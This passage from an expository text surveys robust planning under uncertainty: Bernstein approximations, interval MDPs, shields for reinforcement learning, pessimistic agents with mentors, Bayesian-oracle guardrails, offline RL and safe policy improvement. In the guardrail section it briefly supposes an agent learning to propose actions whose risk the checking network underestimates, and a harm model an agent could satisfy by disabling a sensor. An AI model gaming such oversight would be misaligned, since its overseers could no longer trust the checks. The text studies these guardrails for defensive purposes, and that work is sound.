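Nemirovski and Shapiro find that, of the convex functions that could replace the exponential, $\max(1+z,0)$ gives the tightest bound, where $z$ is the scaled excess load. But they know of no efficient way to compute its average, even for a sum of simple independent quantities. The exponential gives a looser bound that splits into one factor per quantity, and they call the resulting method the Bernstein approximation.

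In one test of the approximation, an investor divides one dollar among cash and 64 risky assets, and wants the highest profit that the portfolio will reach with 95 per cent probability. The comparison method is scenario sampling, which draws many possible outcomes and requires the portfolio to reach the target profit in all of them.

| Method | Target profit, per cent | Missed the target in 10,000 simulations, per cent |
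|---|---|---|
| Upper limit on what any portfolio can achieve | 7.99 | – |
| Bernstein approximation | 5.86 | 0.2 |
| Bernstein approximation, tuned | 6.89 | 4.3 |
| Scenario sampling, 14,684 scenarios | 5.57 | 0.1 |
| Scenario sampling, tuned to 550 scenarios | 6.74 | 4.0 |
| Protection against every outcome | 0 | – |

An investor who insists on protection against every outcome keeps all the money in cash. The Bernstein approximation achieves nearly three-quarters of the upper limit, but it is so cautious that the portfolio misses its target in only 0.2 per cent of cases, when 5 per cent would be acceptable. To make it less cautious, Nemirovski and Shapiro raised the risk limit in the formula from 5 to 30 per cent, then confirmed by simulation that the actual risk stayed below 5 per cent. The tuned guarantee therefore depends on the simulation as well as the formula.

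### Expected losses and failure-free trials

Expected-utility maximisers can use safe approximations too, since they can often find an upper limit on an expected loss that would be hard to compute exactly. In the investor's problem, the Bernstein method used a single known distribution, as a Bayesian would, although Nemirovski and Shapiro extend it to sets of distributions.

The road network from the first section, where roads fail independently, is an example. Suppose each road fails with probability 1 per cent, and the planner finds three routes between the towns, each with four roads and none shared. Each route fails with probability $1-0.99^4$, or 3.94 per cent, and all three fail with probability 0.0061 per cent. The network may have hundreds of other roads, but they cannot raise the probability that the towns lose contact. If losing contact costs a million, the expected loss is at most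 about 61.

When no such structure is available, the Bayesian can run trials. If a system fails with probability $p$, the chance of seeing no failure in $N$ independent trials is $(1-p)^N$, or roughly $e^{-pN}$. This drops below 5 per cent once $N$ reaches about $3/p$. An engineer therefore needs about three million trials without a failure to certify with 95 per cent confidence that failures are rarer than one in a million. If one failure occurs, the engineer needs about 4.7 million trials in total. Using a uniform prior over $p$ instead of a confidence level reduces the requirement by one trial.

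For the truck, the exponential bound gives the same one-in-a-million limit with a reserve of 53 kilograms and no trials. Computing the bound takes no longer for a tiny risk than for a large one. But it requires the deviations to be independent and symmetric, whereas trials require only samples from the true distribution.

Choosing a plan by sampling takes far more samples than checking an existing plan. To confirm with 99 per cent confidence that a given plan fails less than 1 per cent of the time, a planner needs 459 failure-free trials. Nemirovski and Shapiro quote a formula that requires 285,063 samples to choose a plan with 200 decision variables by scenario sampling, at the same risk and confidence levels.

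### Dividing a continuous range into cells

Outer approximation also lets engineers apply MDP methods to machines whose states vary continuously. They divide the range of positions or temperatures into cells and treat each cell as one state. The probability of moving to another cell depends on the exact starting point, so they compute its lowest and highest values over the cell. The result is an interval MDP, and the sorting rule computes its worst case quickly. Because the intervals cover every point in the cell, the robust value is a valid guarantee for the continuous machine. The machine may be at a different point each time it returns to a cell, so the probabilities can change over time, but Grand-Clément proves that this doesn't lower the guarantee when the set is state-action-rectangular.

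Suppose a cell contains every robot position $x$ between 0 and 1, and the wind moves the robot by a random amount, uniform between −1 and 1. Positions above 1 are dangerous. The chance of ending there is $x/2$, which ranges from 0 to 50 per cent across the cell. A robot at 0.1 has a true risk of 5 per cent, but the certified limit is 50 per cent, the highest risk in the cell. Halving the cell lowers this robot's limit to 25 per cent. With four continuous variables, halving every cell in each direction multiplies the number of cells by 16.

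The *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (2025) describes a benchmark of this kind, in which a controller has to keep four variables of a heating system within set ranges for six steps. The interval model had 1,225 states and four control inputs. Computing the tables of lower and upper probabilities took 4.35 and 4.60 seconds. Finding the controller took 0.23 seconds for both bounds together, so nearly all the time went into building the approximation rather than worst-case planning.

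Intervals can be needlessly loose because they limit each destination separately. Suppose a robot may land in any of four cells, each with a probability between 0 and ½, and two of the cells are dangerous. The intervals allow a 100 per cent chance of danger even if the two dangerous cells together always have probability ½. *Beyond Interval MDPs* (Gracia and Lahijanian, 2025) adds limits on groups of cells, which would correct this. It also proposes a simpler model that gives each group a fixed probability and lets the opponent choose any cell within it. The worst case can then be computed by finding the worst cell in each group, without solving any linear programs. In the paper's experiments, this model offered a good compromise between accuracy, memory and time.

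A controller can have a pessimistic safety guarantee without choosing every input pessimistically. *Temporal Logic Control of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems with Online Performance Optimization* (2026) first uses an interval MDP to find a set of policies that all meet a safety requirement with a certified minimum probability. While the machine runs, a second program chooses the best-performing control inputs that this set allows. The second program's workload grows exponentially with the number of cells, so optimising performance can take more computation than certifying safety.

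### Shields

A shield is a program that checks each action a learning agent proposes and blocks it if the risk may be too high. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how engineers compute a shield before the agent starts.

1. They build an MDP that includes only the features relevant to safety, which can be much smaller than the agent's full problem.
2. They specify what must not happen and set a probability threshold.
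3. For each state and action, a computer finds the probability of a violation if the agent takes that action and then acts as safely as possible. Where other players are involved, it can assume that they choose the most harmful moves.
4. While the agent runs, the shield blocks actions that don't meet the threshold.

The assumption in step 3 is optimistic because an agent that takes one risk may take another. Suppose a robot passes 100 shortcuts, each with a 1 per cent chance of a crash, and can avoid all of them. If the threshold is 1 per cent, the shield permits every shortcut. A robot that takes them all crashes with probability $1-0.99^{100}$, or 63 per cent. One remedy is to subtract each risk from a total allowance. With an allowance of 5 per cent, the robot can take five shortcuts and must then avoid the rest.

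A shield should work whatever the agent tries to do, so *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) tests its shields with a greedy agent that ignores safety, one that has learned to prefer safe actions, and one that picks actions at random. In one test problem, the agent has to serve as many requests as possible before a battery runs out. Because a shield that blocks almost every action is safe but useless, the experiments compare the new shields with three simpler ones on both safety and the number of actions they permit.

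### What the guarantee assumes

All these guarantees depend on the true model being in the set, which is uncertain when the set comes from data. According to Grand-Clément, the policy achieves its computed guarantee at least as often as the set contains the true model, and possibly more often, because a policy can also perform well under models outside the set. If the set is built from separate confidence intervals, it contains the true model only when every interval contains its true value. If a planner estimates 1,000 probabilities and gives each a 95 per cent confidence interval, about 50 intervals will miss. Using 99.995 per cent confidence for each interval is enough for 95 per cent confidence in all of them, because the 1,000 chances of error then add up to 5 per cent.

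A shield that learns its model may permit dangerous actions or block harmless ones until its estimates are good. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a program re-estimates the MDP after every 1,000 episodes and computes a new shield, using pessimistic settings by default. The experiments compare an agent using this shield with an unshielded agent and with an agent whose shield uses the true MDP, which should perform best. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) uses one batch of data to enlarge the region that its shield treats as safe and a second batch to certify the enlargement, so a region that looks safe only by luck in the first batch must still pass a test on the second.

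The utility function or safety requirement must also include the harm that matters. The heating controller's guarantee covers only the variables and ranges in the requirement, so the controller could meet it while running up an enormous energy bill. A limit on expected loss can also allow a rare disaster. For example, a limit of 1 allows a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 1,000.

Finally, the decision maker must have an acceptable action to fall back on. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* assumes an initial region where, at each step, some action keeps the system inside the region with high probability. The investor could keep everything in cash, and a parked car can stay parked, but an aircraft can't stop in mid-air. A loose outer approximation makes this condition harder to meet, because it can make every action look too dangerous even when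 one is safe. The shield must then let the agent take some action it can't certify.

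## Agents that act on a pessimistic estimate

A learning agent has to build its set of models from experience, and it may never have seen the disasters it most needs to avoid. Several proposed agents use probabilities or error estimates from learning to decide which models are plausible, and then act as if the most pessimistic of those models were true.

### A pessimist with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, give their agent a prior over a countable list of world models, which it updates as a Bayesian would. A number $\beta$ between 0 and 1 sets how pessimistic it is. The agent also has a mentor, who could be a human or a policy already known to be safe. At each step it does the following:

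1. Rank the models by posterior probability, and take them from the top until they account for more than a share $\beta$ of the total.
2. Find the policy with the highest worst-case value over those models.
3. Draw one world model and one model of the mentor at random from the agent's current beliefs, and compute what the mentor would earn in that world.
4. If this exceeds the worst-case value by more than a random positive margin, or if the worst-case value is zero, let the mentor choose the action. Otherwise, take the first action of the policy from step 2.

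Their main safety theorem concerns any event $E$ that has not happened yet, such as a leak of toxic gas. With probability at least

$$1-\frac{1-\beta}{w_E},$$

the agent never causes $E$ for the first time. Here $w_E$ is the prior probability of a "doom model", which matches the true world until $E$ happens and then gives zero reward forever. Nobody has to describe $E$ to the agent, but the list must contain both the true world and the doom model. Cohen and Hutter ensure the second by including every model that runs within some limit on time and memory, provided a program can recognise $E$ within a slightly tighter limit. They also assume that true rewards never fall below some positive amount.

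Suppose pressing an untried button is worth 0.9 in the true world and leaving it alone is worth 0.5. In the doom model, leaving it alone is also worth 0.5, but pressing is worth 0. A Bayesian agent that gives the doom model a probability of 1 per cent expects 0.891 from pressing, so it presses. A pessimist with $\beta=0.995$ has to include the doom model to reach the required share, so it values pressing at 0 and leaves the button alone.

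No observation can count against the doom model before $E$ happens, because until then it makes the same predictions as the true model. The ratio of their probabilities stays fixed, so the doom model can become negligible only if the true model does too. Let $p^*$ be the posterior of the true model and $p_j$ that of model $j$, and let $P^*(z)$ and $P_j(z)$ be the probabilities they give to the next observation $z$. The average value of $1/p^*$ after that observation is

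$$\sum_z P^*(z)\,\frac{\sum_j p_jP_j(z)}{p^*P^*(z)}\ \le\ \frac1{p^*},$$

since $P^*(z)$ cancels and each model's probabilities add up to 1. So $1/p^*$ never grows on average. By Ville's inequality, a non-negative quantity like this has a probability of at most $\delta$ of ever reaching $1/\delta$ times its starting value, just as a gambler at fair odds has at most a one-in-ten chance of multiplying her money tenfold. The posterior of the true model therefore stays above $\delta$ times its prior with probability at least $1-\delta$. Setting $\delta=(1-\beta)/w_E$ keeps the doom model's posterior above $1-\beta$, which is too much for the agent to leave out.

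The theorem can require extreme pessimism. If the true model has a prior of one in a thousand and the doom model is a thousand times less likely still, 99 per cent safety requires $1-\beta$ to be one in a hundred million. Letting the mentor act alone for a while relaxes this requirement. If it raises the true model's probability to one half, $1-\beta$ can be five in a million.

The theorem covers one event at a time and doesn't distinguish good novel events from bad ones. If $E$ is reaching the thousandth step, no action avoids it, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably defer to the mentor at that step. Cohen and Hutter prove that the probability of deferring falls to zero in the long run and that the agent's policy eventually does at least as well as the mentor's, but they have no bound on how long this takes. The agent can also outperform its mentor. In one example, the mentor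 chooses with equal probability between an action with reward 1 and one with reward ½, and the agent learns to choose the better action more than half the time, however high $\beta$ is.

They write that "the price of this is intractability", and the agent is practical only with very simple models. An appendix gives a planning algorithm that lists every possible history up to a cut-off. With a discount factor of 0.9 and an error of 0.01, the cut-off is 44 steps. Two actions, two observations and two rewards then produce $8^{44}$ histories, or about $5\times10^{39}$. A Bayesian planner searching the same tree would have to visit as many.

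The algorithm also takes a new minimum over the plausible models at every step, although the agent's definition holds one model fixed throughout. This can make the computed value too low, as in the example of the boat and the changing tide, but it avoids a search for the single worst model. The safety argument still holds because the doom model assigns zero to any action that causes $E$. In this version, the robust step adds little to a computation that is already infeasible.

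### A bound on the probability of harm

The same fact about posteriors can be used to check individual actions. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, design a guardrail, which blocks risky actions as a shield does but doesn't require the true model. Let $h_i$ be the probability of harm under model $i$ and $p_i$ the model's posterior, with stars for the true model, whose prior is $\pi^*$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, $p^*$ never falls below $\delta\pi^*$, so

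$$h^*\ \le\ \frac{p^*h^*}{\delta\pi^*}\ \le\ \max_i\frac{p_ih_i}{\delta\pi^*}.$$

This is usually too loose to be useful. With 1,024 equally likely models and $\delta=0.05$, it multiplies the largest $p_ih_i$ by 20,480, and the result will often be above 1.

Discarding implausible models first gives a tighter bound. The guardrail ranks the models by posterior and keeps each one whose posterior is at least $\alpha$ times the combined posterior of itself and every model ranked above it. That combined posterior is never more than 1, so if $\alpha<\delta\pi^*$, the true model stays in the set with probability at least $1-\delta$. When it does, the highest probability of harm given by any model in the set is an upper limit on the true probability of harm.

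Suppose three models have posteriors of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, and put the probability that an action causes harm at 1, 2 and 60 per cent respectively. The posterior-weighted average is 4.2 per cent. With $\alpha=0.04$ the guardrail keeps all three models and reports 60 per cent. With $\alpha=0.1$ it drops the third and reports 2 per cent, which is less cautious than the average. Taking the worst case over a badly chosen set of models can therefore be more dangerous than expected-utility reasoning.

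If the observations are independent draws from one distribution, no $\alpha$ is needed. After enough data, the true model almost surely has the highest posterior. Let $c$ be the model with the largest $p_ih_i$. Then

$$p^*h_c\ \ge\ p_ch_c\ \ge\ p^*h^*,$$

and dividing by $p^*$ shows that $h_c$ is at least the true risk. But the theorem doesn't give the amount of data required, and an agent that changes its behaviour as it learns doesn't produce such observations.

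Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a slot machine with ten arms. Each arm has ten yes-or-no features, and a hidden list, one of 1,024 possible, determines which features pay. The machine explodes if a payout exceeds a threshold, which they set near the average payout of the best arm, so an agent that pursues reward tends to choose dangerous arms. Each of the 10,000 episodes lasted at most 25 steps.

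| Guardrail | Result |
|---|---|
| Uses the true model | Almost no explosions under a strict limit on harm; many when the limit was 10 per cent per step |
| Averages over the posterior | No explosions under strict limits, frequent ones under looser limits |
| Worst case, $\alpha$ near 0 | Rejected almost every action; few explosions and little reward |
| Worst case, middling $\alpha$ | Similar to averaging, sometimes better and sometimes worse |
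| Worst case, $\alpha$ near 1 | Rarely rejected an action; frequent explosions |

Proving a bound with 95 per cent confidence here requires $\alpha$ to be below 0.00005, which is at the cautious end of the range. Small risks add up, as with the robot's shortcuts. Even with the true model, 25 steps that each carry a 10 per cent risk would give a 93 per cent chance of an explosion.

A worst-case rule has an advantage over averaging when plausible models differ on what counts as harm. In one model, "harm" could mean that harm has occurred, and in another, that a sensor has recorded it. The two make identical predictions while the sensor works, so the data can't separate them. A guardrail with a small enough $\alpha$ will probably keep both models, and it can then reject an action that disables the sensor if tampering counts as harm in the first model.

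With 1,024 models, a computer can list the whole posterior. With richer models, it has to estimate the posterior, which is the first step that takes a lot of computation. Guardrails that average over models need this estimate too. Finding the worst case then requires a further search, because the models that matter may be rare. Sampling can miss them as easily as it misses rare disasters, since a model with a posterior of 0.00005 turns up on average only once in 20,000 samples. Bengio and colleagues call approximating the plausible set "much more difficult than approximating the posterior alone".

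One suggestion is to train a neural network to sample plausible and cautious models, which would move much of the computation from decision time to training. But the proof doesn't cover the network's mistakes, and an agent trained to get its proposals accepted might learn to find actions whose risk the network underestimates.

### Learning from old records

Offline reinforcement learning looks for a good policy using only existing records, such as those of a hospital that has years of treatment data but no permission to experiment. Suppose one treatment is worth 2 and doctors have tried it 10,000 times, while they have tried each of 100 worthless treatments once. If every result includes normally distributed noise with variance 1, at least one worthless treatment will have a recorded average above 2 about 90 per cent of the time, so a program that picks the highest average will usually pick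 a worthless treatment.

In *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, Jin, Yang and Wang (2020) subtract a penalty $\Gamma(a)$ from the estimated value of each action $a$. The penalty must be large enough that, with high probability, no estimate is wrong by more than its penalty. In the example, the penalty could be 3.3 divided by the square root of the number of trials. A worthless treatment tried only once would then need a result above about 5.3 to win, which practically never happens.

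Let $\mu$ be the true value of an action, $\hat\mu$ its estimate, $\hat a$ the chosen action and $a^*$ the best one. If every error is within its penalty, then

$$\mu(\hat a)\ \ge\ \hat\mu(\hat a)-\Gamma(\hat a)\ \ge\ \hat\mu(a^*)-\Gamma(a^*)\ \ge\ \mu(a^*)-2\,\Gamma(a^*).$$

The learner loses at most twice the penalty on the best action, however little it knows about the others. In problems with many steps, it works backwards and subtracts a penalty at each step, and it loses at most twice the total penalty that the best policy would incur on average. The records need to cover only that policy's path well.

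When rewards and transitions are linear in $d$ known features $\phi$ of the state and action, Jin and colleagues have a formula for the penalty:

$$\Gamma=b\,\sqrt{\phi^{\top}\Lambda^{-1}\phi},\qquad \Lambda=I+\sum_{\text{records}}\phi\phi^{\top},$$

where $b$ is a constant that depends on the desired confidence. The penalty is large for combinations of features that are rare in the records. The learner already uses $\Lambda$ in the regression that estimates the values. With 100 features, the penalty takes about 10,000 multiplications per action and the value estimate only 100, but the formula replaces any search for a worst model. The robust step adds a modest, predictable amount of work. The resulting policy is also close to the best that any method could learn from the same records, up to factors that depend on $d$ and the number of steps.

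Large neural networks have no such formula. *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (2026) describes two common substitutes. One keeps the new policy close to the actions in the data, and the other trains the value estimates to discourage actions that the data don't support. Neither by itself guarantees a penalty that covers the error, so the theorem may not apply.

A Bayesian can also avoid being fooled by luck by using a prior. In the hospital example, suppose the prior for each treatment's value is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. One result then moves the estimate only halfway from 0 to that result, so a worthless treatment wins only if its single result is above 4. The chance that any of the 100 gets such a result is about 0.3 per cent.

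*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to realistic tasks. Its method, NEUBAY, learns a posterior over world models and trains an agent to maximise average return across them. The agent uses its whole history to adapt. NEUBAY was competitive with the leading conservative methods on two standard benchmarks, D4RL and NeoRL, and set new records on seven datasets.

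The Bayesian method has to train several world models and an agent with memory, and it needs simulated runs of several hundred steps. Ni and colleagues found these long runs essential for preventing inflated value estimates once they had removed the conservatism. A conservative method that learns values directly from the records needs no world model, only an extra term in its training objective. Pessimism therefore seems to save computation here, although benchmark scores can't confirm this and running times depend heavily on the implementation.

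Pessimism does worst when the records are poor. Suppose they show only that action A gives a reward of 0.1, and nobody has tried B, which gives a fixed reward somewhere between 0 and 1. Over 100 steps, a pessimist stays with A and gets a total reward of 10. A Bayesian with a uniform prior tries B once, keeps the better action, and has an expected total of about 50. Ni and colleagues likewise found in a simple bandit problem that the Bayesian approach did well on low-quality data where conservatism failed. But the pessimist with a mentor is designed to avoid experiments like trying B, and a benchmark that measures only average return doesn't show whether such an experiment would have been catastrophic elsewhere.

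### No worse than the current policy

A company that already has a working policy may care less about an absolute guarantee than about not making things worse. Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, look for the policy whose smallest improvement over the current one, the baseline, is largest:

$$\max_\pi\ \min_{m\in M}\big[V_m(\pi)-V_m(\pi_B)\big],$$

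where $V_m(\pi)$ is the value of policy $\pi$ under model $m$ and $\pi_B$ is the baseline. Keeping the baseline gives an improvement of zero, so the best policy can't be worse than the baseline as long as the true model is in $M$.

It is NP-hard to find that policy, and also NP-hard to find the worst model for a given new policy. Both problems remain NP-hard even for state-action-rectangular sets, where the ordinary robust rule takes polynomial time at a fixed discount factor. As with minimax regret, a change in the model that lowers the new policy's value may also lower the baseline's. The problem becomes tractable if the planner knows exactly what happens under the baseline's actions, because the baseline's value is then a constant.

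A simpler method computes the new policy's worst case and the baseline's best case separately, and switches only if the first is higher. This keeps the safety guarantee but can reject obvious improvements. Suppose the new policy earns 1 more at the start, and then both policies pass through an uncertain state worth 10 or −10. The new policy is worth 11 or −9 and the baseline 10 or −10, so switching always gains 1. The simpler method compares −9 with 10 and keeps the baseline.

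Petrik and colleagues propose a better approximation that treats the estimates for the baseline's actions as exact. It finds the improvement in this example and needs only an ordinary robust solver. However, it shrinks the set of models, so its guarantee depends on having plenty of data about the baseline. In their simulations it gave the largest improvements when data were scarce, whereas a planner that treated the estimated model as exact could do much worse than the baseline.

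Another method, safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB), avoids worst-case computation. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) explains that SPIBB changes the baseline policy only where there are enough data. Suppose the baseline chooses three actions with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the data contain too few examples of the third. SPIBB keeps the third at 0.2 and assigns the remaining 0.8 to whichever of the other two has the higher estimated value. Repeating this step within ordinary policy iteration produces a policy that, with high probability, is at most a specified amount worse than the baseline.

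*Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents SPIBB as a practical alternative to requiring an approximate improvement under every plausible MDP. SPIBB achieves robustness by counting how often each action appears in the records, without searching for a worst-case model. However, the planner may miss improvements in rarely visited states.

For a single yes-or-no decision, such as whether to treat a patient, a statistical test can be enough. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) uses one part of the data to propose a policy that may abstain on some cases, and applies the baseline to those cases. It adopts the combined policy only if the lower confidence limit on its improvement over the baseline, calculated from another part of the data, is above zero. In more than 2,000 simulated repetitions, the method adopted a worse policy at most 5 per cent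 of the time.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want guarantees of this kind for AI systems in general. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, argues that above some level of risk or capability, developers should have to provide strong evidence that a system is safe. The proposal has three components:

- a world model, which describes how actions affect the world and can be a distribution over several hypotheses;
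- a safety specification, which defines the unacceptable outcomes;
- a verifier, which checks whether an action or policy meets the specification.

Engineers already have all three for some small machines, such as the heating system in the last section. Bengio and colleagues' guardrail is a step towards a verifier that also handles uncertainty about the world model, though they tested it with only 1,024 models and a harm defined by a single number. They call it an open question whether and how anyone can carry out the wider programme.

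In this programme, the robust step shifts much of the work to before the system acts, when someone has to build the world model and the specification. A proof that covers a large set of models can then spare the verifier from choosing among them. If the set is simple, as with intervals, checking it may take less computation than averaging over a detailed prior. A general AI system would need a model that covers far more than a heating system, and nobody has shown that a set of such models would be simple to describe or check.

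### Inaction, the choice of set and the cost of data

An agent that considers enough models can find, for every action, one that predicts disaster. Cohen and Hutter cite experiments by Chris Gaskett in 2003 in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good. The slot-machine guardrail with a tiny $\alpha$ rejected nearly every arm. The usual remedy is a fallback, such as the pessimistic agent's mentor or the baseline in safe policy improvement. In the slot-machine experiment, the episode ended when the guardrail had rejected every arm. A human mentor can't choose actions for a machine that has to react within milliseconds. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a mentor's demonstrations could also limit excessive caution in their design, but they list this as an open problem.

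The guarantees also depend on which models and thresholds people choose. Suppose an action causes harm half the time, but the agent has only two models, which it initially considers equally likely. The first puts the probability of harm at 0.4 and the second at 0.6. Each harmful outcome multiplies the odds in favour of the second model by 1.5, and each harmless one divides them by 1.5. Bengio and colleagues use a similar example with coins to show that the posterior may never settle. Whenever harmless outcomes outnumber harmful ones by at least 12, the second model's posterior is below 1 per cent. A guardrail with $\alpha=0.01$ then excludes that model and reports a maximum risk of 40 per cent, although the true risk is 50 per cent.

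Including more models makes such an error less likely, but it increases the computation and spreads the prior more thinly. $\alpha$ then has to be smaller, which makes the agent more timid. Bengio and colleagues hope to derive bounds from partial explanations instead, so that no single model would have to be right about everything. Infra-Bayesian hypotheses are designed for the same purpose.

Forming the set from data can take more effort than computing with it. Petrik and colleagues give a formula for how far the true probabilities may lie from the estimates. If a planner with $S$ states and $A$ actions observes each state-action pair $N$ times, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the absolute errors for every pair add up to no more than

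$$\sqrt{\frac2N\,\ln\frac{SA\,2^S}{\delta}}.$$

With 100 states, four actions and 95 per cent confidence, 39 observations of each state-action pair rule out no transition probabilities, because the limit on their total error is still above 2, the largest error possible. Reducing the limit to 0.1 takes about 15,700 observations of each pair, or 6.3 million altogether. Knowing how part of the system behaves can greatly reduce this number. In one experiment, a planner trades energy using a battery whose physics is well understood, so only the movements between ten price levels are uncertain. By the same formula, about 2,450 observations of each price level would be enough to reduce the limit to 0.1.

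More data can't always solve the problem. Cohen and Hutter object that an agent could learn every transition probability approximately only by visiting the failures that a robust policy is supposed to prevent. Their own agent avoids this by keeping untested models that predict disaster, but it often asks for help early on. Pessimistic offline learning and SPIBB also don't need a record of the disaster, but they aren't guaranteed to find a better policy if the records don't contain evidence for one.
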